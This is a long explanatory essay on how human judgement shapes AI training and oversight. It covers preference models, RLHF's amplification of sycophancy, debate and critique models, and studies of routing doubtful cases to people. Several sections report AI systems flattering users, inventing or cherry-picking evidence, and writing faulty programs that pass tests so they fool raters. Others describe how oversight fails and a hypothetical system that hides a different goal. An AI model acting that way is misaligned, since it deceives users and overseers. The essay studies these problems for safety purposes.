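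If a user picks a short answer over a long one, she may value brevity, or she may have distrusted a claim in the long answer. One choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they lead to different predictions about which answer she will prefer next.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that using a score means assuming people can always weigh their values against each other. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If she hesitates between them, a Bradley-Terry model would give them nearly equal scores. If her preferences later change, no formula determines whether an AI system should serve the old ones or the new ones.

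Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim for standards that suit an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would have to agree on these standards. A good assistant would help with the emigration decision by making the options clearer, without claiming to know which was best. The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. People planning a trip or buying groceries are usually willing to trade cost against comfort, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score may be adequate there.

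One argument for measuring preferences is that they can be observed. A choice between two specific answers is also less ambiguous than a stated value, since two people may both endorse fairness and mean incompatible things by it. Developers can test whether a reward model predicts comparisons that they held back from its training, but nobody has an equally simple test for a claim about someone's deeper values. A company that set preferences aside might also replace people's choices with its own idea of what is good for them.

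Researchers can observe people's choices but have to infer their values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters sometimes reward a confident answer that is wrong. Such a rater might like confidence, or might have wanted the truth and missed the error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that researchers can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if they favour the simplest explanation. Researchers therefore also need an assumption about how people go wrong, and it has to come from a source other than the observed behaviour.

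The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they personally like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard those judgements as useful evidence about the standards an assistant should meet, but object to treating the judgements themselves as the goal. The difference matters most when a rater's choice conflicts with her own standards, as when she rewards flattery but says she wants honesty. Asking for her reasons would at least expose the conflict, but people can be wrong about their reasons, and someone would still have to decide whether the AI should follow her choice or her standards.

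## Why is this research said to matter for AI that serves what people want?

If raters reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to flatter, even if the same raters say they want honesty. Some AI researchers conclude that nobody can build AI that reliably does what people want without studying how people judge. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers train and check AI models partly by human judgement.
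2. Human judgement has systematic errors.
3. Training can therefore reward what looks good instead of what is good.
4. These errors matter more as AI output becomes harder to assess.
5. So developers must study how people judge AI output, both alone and with help from AI.

### Irving and Askell's proposal

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, first made this argument in full in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They thought human values were too complicated to write down as rules, so developers would have to ask people a great many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train a model on the answers.

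People can answer such questions badly because they have biases, because they may lack the expertise (judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for instance, takes knowledge of medicine and law), or because some questions take too long to work out. Their answers can also depend on how the question is worded. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, mentions that people judge how wrong an action is differently if the question contains the word "morally".

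For Irving and Askell, a bad answer is one that the person would change if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time to think and had her biases pointed out. Philosophers call the end point of this process *reflective equilibrium*. Nobody can observe it, and Irving and Askell admit it may not be well defined for real people.

They focused on a training method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose a woman asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If both systems argue well, they will focus on the points that matter most, so she can choose without comparing everything about the two places.

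Irving and Askell suspected that debate between AI systems corrects a judge's mistakes only if her ability is above some threshold, where honest arguments win. With a less able judge, the systems could win by exploiting her biases, which would make her mistakes worse. AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed testing whether people are above the threshold by having other people play the AI debaters.

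Informal trials tested this kind of debate with people. In one game, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, with one of them lying. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, since people are slow to invent them and an AI might not be. Another trial used a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. She believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed her mistake. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this problem in the next trial.

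AI systems can now argue fluently, so there is less need for human stand-ins, but people still have to judge the arguments.

Some people in the field later complained that others read the title of Irving and Askell's paper, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", too broadly. The paper led to few jobs, perhaps two a year at most, and these suited psychologists who could run large experiments and write programs, not most anthropologists or economists. But Irving and Askell partly invited the broad reading by listing economics, political science and law among the relevant fields and writing that the experiments would need no background in machine learning.

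### Where human errors enter training

When software can check an answer, by running tests on a program or verifying a proof, developers can reward correct answers directly instead of relying on human ratings. People still choose the tests, but the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the answer convincing. Advice, summaries and explanations can rarely be checked this way, so developers usually score them with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers.

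Random errors in people's ratings largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so they do limited harm. Errors that most raters share don't cancel out, and training an AI on the ratings can enlarge them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens with *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

In a simplified version of their analysis, a chatbot can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that agree before training, $q$ the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing answer, and $\beta$ how hard training pushes towards high-scoring answers. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the new share $p'$ satisfies

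$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the chatbot agrees with the mistake 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. With that preference fixed, the chatbot will agree 34% of the time after training if $\beta$ is 1, 54% if it is 5, and 76% if it is 10.

Under the same formula, if raters preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, stronger training would make the chatbot agree with the mistake less often. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training would change little unless training was very strong. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned scores often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, so developers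 can correct this kind of bias once they know about it.

### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training from human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing in general, which is worse than flattery because flattery is fairly easy to recognise. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

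| Task | Rise in the share of all outputs that people approved | Rise in the share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward based on chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, they invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests people tended to try. Nobody had trained them to mislead. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on these.

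The reading results are better evidence for the argument than the programming results, particularly the row based on chatbot users' preferences, because developers use such data. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, not by being judged by people. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. The experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not how often it happens in today's products.

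### Does the problem grow as AI improves?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research is hard, at least for tasks without clear criteria on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a research agent might save a test for hidden bad behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

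But better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and reviewers miss half of these errors, so 10% of all answers contain an uncaught error. If a later model gets only 5% wrong and reviewers miss 90% of these errors, the figure falls to 4.5%. Users get fewer wrong answers even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors. Whether the problem grows therefore depends on how fast accuracy improves compared with how fast checking gets harder, and on how much damage each remaining error does.

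Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about the damage that could follow if researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI system is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here researchers may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

### Does it follow that developers must study people?

Developers need to know which errors people make if they train AI on people's judgements, but they could also try to rely on those judgements less. Bowkis and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that it behaves equally well on the ones they can't. Someone would then have to predict whether it does, without checking directly.

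Another possibility is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge output they couldn't judge well alone. Debate is one version. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), such methods have shown progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. The practical value of the research that Irving and Askell called for is therefore still largely unproven.

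### A more accurate model can make people do worse

Developers would have a reason to study people who use AI even if they never trained on human ratings. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that developers should consider an update's effect on users as well as its accuracy. Their example is a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

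The researchers tested this in a game where players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could also get the right answer without Marvin, but this earned nothing. They could tell when Marvin would be wrong from the objects' visible features, such as colour and shape, but had to learn the pattern from experience.

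Suppose a player has worked out which 20 of 100 objects Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then makes Marvin right on 85 objects, but 10 of its 15 errors are on objects where she used to trust it. If she keeps accepting its advice on the same 80 objects, she gets 70 right and 10 wrong and earns $1.20. If all 15 errors had been among the original 20, she would still have earned $3.20, or $3.40 once she learned to trust Marvin on the other five.

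Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better than they would have with no update if theirs brought no new errors, but worse if it brought new kinds of error.

Developers can measure this before releasing a new version by calculating the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When Bansal and colleagues trained models on real data about reoffending, loans and deaths in hospital, this share ranged from 40% to 76%, although the new models were better overall. Their old models had learned from only 200 cases and the new ones from 5,000, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility came with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to individual users,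 since an update that disrupts one person's habits may not affect another's.

The players eventually learned the new pattern because they saw the result after every round, but a doctor would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back. The argument also applies only where people choose which advice to accept, because if the AI works alone, the more accurate version is better.

### Keeping people in control of their own lives

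People may also want to make some decisions themselves even if an AI would decide better. Someone choosing a career might reasonably prefer her own choice to a slightly better one made for her.

OpenAI now includes this idea in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

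New text in OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that aims only for immediate approval or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will change her mind as a decision she has already made.

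Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Suppose a user asks the model to pick her pension fund because she doesn't want to think about it. Picking one would be faithful to her intent, but explaining the options first would do more to strengthen her ability to choose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

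Developers can't read a model's answers or ask users if they are satisfied to find out whether the model supports people's agency. People may not notice how far a model has steered them, as in the farming trial. Developers could run similar trials on their own assistants, again choosing the assistant's preferences at random.

### Could AI feedback replace human raters?

One objection to the main argument is that developers may soon need few human ratings. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, people write down principles and an AI model uses them to compare answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as evidence that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that asking which of two answers is better confuses quality with agreeableness, a problem that collecting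 more comparisons won't fix. It argues that training on rules about what a model must not do would be better.

The reply is that people still have to write the rules and check that the AI applies them as intended. Suppose an AI rates 100,000 pairs of answers, and people rate 1,000 of the same pairs as a check. If both tend to prefer flattering answers, they will agree on most pairs, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the AI's ratings are sound. Each human judgement also affects more of the training when there are fewer of them. The objection does change which people are worth studying, because how a few careful experts write and test rules would matter more than how thousands of hurried raters compare answers.

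### What if people become the weak part?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) accept much of this worry, writing that the human checking AI output "is fast becoming the weak link". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) likewise point out that people find it harder to add value once the AI outperforms them on its own, as the 2024 meta-analysis found. If so, removing people from oversight might improve it.

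Both groups reply that people remain useful as long as they make different mistakes from the AI. On 3,957 questions related to AI safety, Shi and colleagues found that groups of three unassisted raters were right and an AI model wrong 12.7% of the time. They chose tasks that AI models found hard, so the share would probably be smaller on ordinary work, and it could shrink as models improve. People's judgement also has to stay different from the AI's when they get help, but the raters in this study corrected fewer of the AI's errors with assistance than without it.

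This reply could eventually fail for questions of fact, but it is more secure for questions about what people want, because a person's own views are part of the evidence no matter how well the AI predicts them.

### Good teamwork and good aims

An AI system can work well with people and still have bad aims. A system that helps a fraudster write more convincing emails works well with its user. A more worrying case is a system that helps its users in every test but secretly pursues a different goal. Its team scores would look the same as those of a trustworthy system. Bowkis and colleagues explain that developers can't test for this directly, because they can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and measurements of the model's internal activity.

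Supporters of the research can accept all of this, because people still have to judge the indirect evidence and may do it badly. Suppose a developer thinks a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and it then passes three tests, each of which a safe system is four times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 1.5%. If all three rest on the same assumption and so amount to one test, the chance is still 20%. Treating such overlapping tests as independent is correlation neglect, the error that radiologists made with their AI's predictions. Studying how people combine evidence could help developers avoid it, but they would still need better tests of what an AI system is aiming for.

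## Can AI help people check the work of other AI systems?

AI can help people check the work of other AI systems, but it is easy to provide the wrong kind of help. In one experiment, people and an AI fact-checker together were more accurate than either alone, and people did best when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. In a larger study of safety-related tasks, AI help made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Reading a debate between two AI systems moved people towards the right answer, but many still got it wrong.

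The simplest form of amplified oversight is a critique model, which reads another model's work and lists its faults. Researchers tried this on summaries in 2022, and in 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critique models also report faults that don't exist (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*), so somebody has to check their critiques too.

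### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating served as the ground truth.

The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

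The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. The 475 human raters, whom the researchers recruited online and who could search the web themselves, were right 75.1% of the time individually. Each sentence had about five or six ratings, and the majority was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

People were therefore worse than the AI overall, but not on the sentences that the AI found hardest. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of its runs agreed. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the majority of raters on 71.3%. The researchers used the raters' answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest:

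| | The 280 doubtful sentences | The other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 169 right | 1,513 right | 1,682 right (87.7%) |
| People decide the doubtful ones | 200 right | 1,513 right | 1,713 right (89.3%) |

(The counts are rounded.) This is routing by confidence. It failed on the radiologist's scans but worked here because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the sentences got harder.

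The researchers chose the 62% cut-off by trying many on these same sentences and picking one of the best, which probably exaggerates the gain a little. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, and routing at 62% worked again when they collected new ratings.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They ran ten groups of about 72 people at the same time. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output. These are individual scores on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

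| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row.)

People who saw the AI's verdict tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. The verdict was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so the bad verdicts cancelled most of the benefit of the good ones. Showing a verdict would do less harm on the easier sentences, where it is usually right, but the AI can decide those alone. Routing therefore changes which kind of help is best, because it leaves people with the cases where the AI's conclusions are least reliable.

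The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A program also checked that every quotation matched the text the search had returned, so raters did not have to worry that the AI had made any up. Selecting the quotations seems to have been what helped, since people who saw only the raw search results scored 68.7%, hardly better than those with no help.

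Neither warnings nor bonus pay prevented over-reliance. Raters were warned on screen that the verdict could be wrong and the summary misleading. In a follow-up, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the verdict still did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people accept bad advice mainly to save effort, although a bonus can't help someone who doesn't realise that checking would change their answer.

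### What practice did to the benefit

The researchers repeated the version with quotations on 264 people to get several assisted ratings for each sentence. The majority answer was right for 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and using those answers raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Part of that rise came from practice, because anyone who had taken part before could join the second run, and many did. The effect of practice showed in a third round, when individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Seeing the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%.

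Routing still worked with the practised raters. Combined accuracy was 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw the quotations. Perhaps they had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's selection added little. If so, a company that keeps the same raters for months would get most of its benefit from deciding which cases to send them, and should test periodically whether the assistant still helps.

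The checker is also old by current standards. A newer one would probably have fewer doubtful cases, and it is unclear whether people would still beat it on those.

### The same idea on safety tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a much broader test. Rishub Jain, who had co-led the fact-checking experiment, also led this one. It had 3,957 questions from eight datasets, and each question had a reference answer. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

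Unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, on 65.3%. The two often made different mistakes:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **AI wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whom to believe would be right 78.0% of the time, whenever at least one of the two was right. A second AI model would be a less useful partner than people, even though it was slightly more accurate. On the questions set aside for testing, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would give 74.9% accuracy, compared with at least 78.1% for choosing between people and either model. The models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

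### Help that spread the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet gave the rater up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater answered the rest and could change Gemini's answers.

Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions, compared with 62.5% without help. But people became much worse at the questions the AI got wrong:

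| | People without help | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (list of answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the questions the AI got right, people improved by 7.3 points with the first method and 11.5 with the second. The average obscures the trade-off between these gains and people catching fewer of the AI's errors. If a human reviewer's purpose is to catch those errors, one who used to catch more than one in three and now catches one in five is much less useful.

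Offering several answers was supposed to help people notice when the AI's first choice was wrong, but it rarely did. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked an answer from the list picked the right one on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about which reply a user preferred. Picking at random would have done better, so the arguments for the wrong answers must have been fairly persuasive.

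The second method left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

In one example, a plausible argument from AI assistants misled raters. The raters had to say which of two replies was preferred by a user who had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. All three unassisted raters correctly chose that reply. Both assistants called the film irrelevant, and all six raters who had an assistant's help chose the other reply. The user had probably mentioned the film in an earlier part of the conversation that the raters couldn't see.

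The drop also appeared when a robot's detailed plan was unsafe, which is where it could matter most. People recognised that these plans were unsafe 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

For these comparisons, the researchers recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a less skilled group would normally do worse on everything. These groups did worse on the AI's errors and better on its correct answers, as one would expect if people were following its advice.

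### Why routing worked in one study and not the other

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, AI model, type of help and way of measuring confidence. For each combination, they used whichever rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's did best on the test questions, which favours this kind of routing. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI, though some combinations did gain. Across all the test questions, following whichever was more consistent, Sonnet or the unassisted people, scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but always choosing correctly between them would have scored 79.1%.

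The cut-off in the fact-checking study was chosen using the same data it was tested on, while the cut-offs in this study were chosen using separate questions. That can't be the main reason the results differ, because routing still gave no gain on average when the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the results.

A more important difference is how well the AI's confidence predicted where people would do better. The fact-checking sentences all posed the same kind of question, and the checker had about 33 runs on each, so low agreement between runs reliably marked sentences on which people did better. The second study had eight kinds of question and only five runs on each question. Among the cultural questions on which Sonnet's runs disagreed, only people were right on 33 and only Sonnet was right on 17. Among the reasoning puzzles on which its runs disagreed, the counts were 11 and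 17. Sending the uncertain cases to people therefore improved results on the cultural questions and worsened them on the reasoning puzzles.

Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly. No rule that sends only doubtful cases to people would have sent them these tasks. On the robot and deception tasks, three of the routing methods all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other tasks.

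Routing by the kind of question might do better than routing by confidence. When a robot's task was simple and fully specified, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people would have accepted. An overseer could send people every task of this kind that Sonnet accepts. But the researchers found this pattern after looking at the results, and such patterns don't always hold in new data. They also had a language model route questions using rules drawn from an earlier study. This approach did about 1 point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

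The two studies largely agree on what to show people. Both found that people repeated more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its answers and arguments. The second study did not test quotations without a verdict, and its assistants couldn't search the web, so they couldn't offer new evidence. The fact-checking study compared the AI's right and wrong verdicts only on sentences where the AI was fairly unsure, so it can't show whether quotations help people catch an AI that is confidently wrong.

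### Debate with people as judges

Irving and Askell wanted to study debates in which a different AI system argues for each answer. Such debates should work if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They would then have an advantage over a single adviser, because each system always has a reason to point out its opponent's mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known facts from ten areas of science and technology. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the country funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable.

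Each participant went through the same steps:

1. She chose the statement she thought was true and rated her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. She read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with instructions to defend one of the statements. They had three turns each, with a limit of 100 words a turn, and wrote at the same time, so that neither could respond to the other until the next turn.
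3. She chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Participants were told not to look anything up. The share who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but this result comes from only 92 of them, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Two other experiments provide more evidence, because people in them also read a debate and chose again before discussing it with anyone. Another group talked to a single AI adviser, which had instructions to argue for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others:

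| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Across the three debate groups, 58 people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Reading a debate seems to help people reach the right answer, but they were still wrong about four times in ten afterwards.

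The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while it rose from 58 to 68 in the group that only read a debate. After a debate, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In the debate-only group and the group that went on to talk to other people, the 28% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. An overseer could accept those judgements and send the rest for further checking.

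Combining several judges' answers also helped a little. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Having people discuss the debate with each other made almost no difference.

The questions were much simpler than most real oversight work, and no experts checked the statements. The rule against looking things up is probably a more important limitation. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could search the web, those who read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts scored 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% scored by people without AI help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the text in any other version. Also, nobody had trained the AI checker to argue both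 sides.

Elasky and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research. Debate helped judges answer questions about a passage when only the debaters could see it, and helped less when the judges could read it too. One explanation is that debate works largely by giving judges facts they don't have. If so, a reviewer with a search engine might do just as well with a page of good quotations as with a debate.

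### Debate with AI models as judges

A company that trains a model on millions of answers can't have people judge a debate about each one, so researchers also test weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that after reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already had the facts, so they could gain little from a debate and might abandon a correct answer.

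Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (the same model in a different role) said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only from the proposer.

Adding the critic improved the judge in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

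In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This is a promising hypothesis that others still need to test, since it rests on only five pairs.

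Judges who saw only the critic's first statement did as well as those who saw the whole debate, and gave the same verdict in at least 94% of cases. For tasks like these, a single critique of the kind CriticGPT produced seems to be enough, and it takes fewer resources than a debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two strong models that disagree work together instead of competing. They look for the exact point on which their disagreement depends, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate, which is about as often as if they had guessed between the two answers.

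The method assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the answer. When they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mostly on the two models and hardly at all on the judge. This may be a good way to get correct answers, but the judge provides little independent checking. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped considerably in the safety study, and two models that share a mistake could agree on a wrong answer without the judge noticing.
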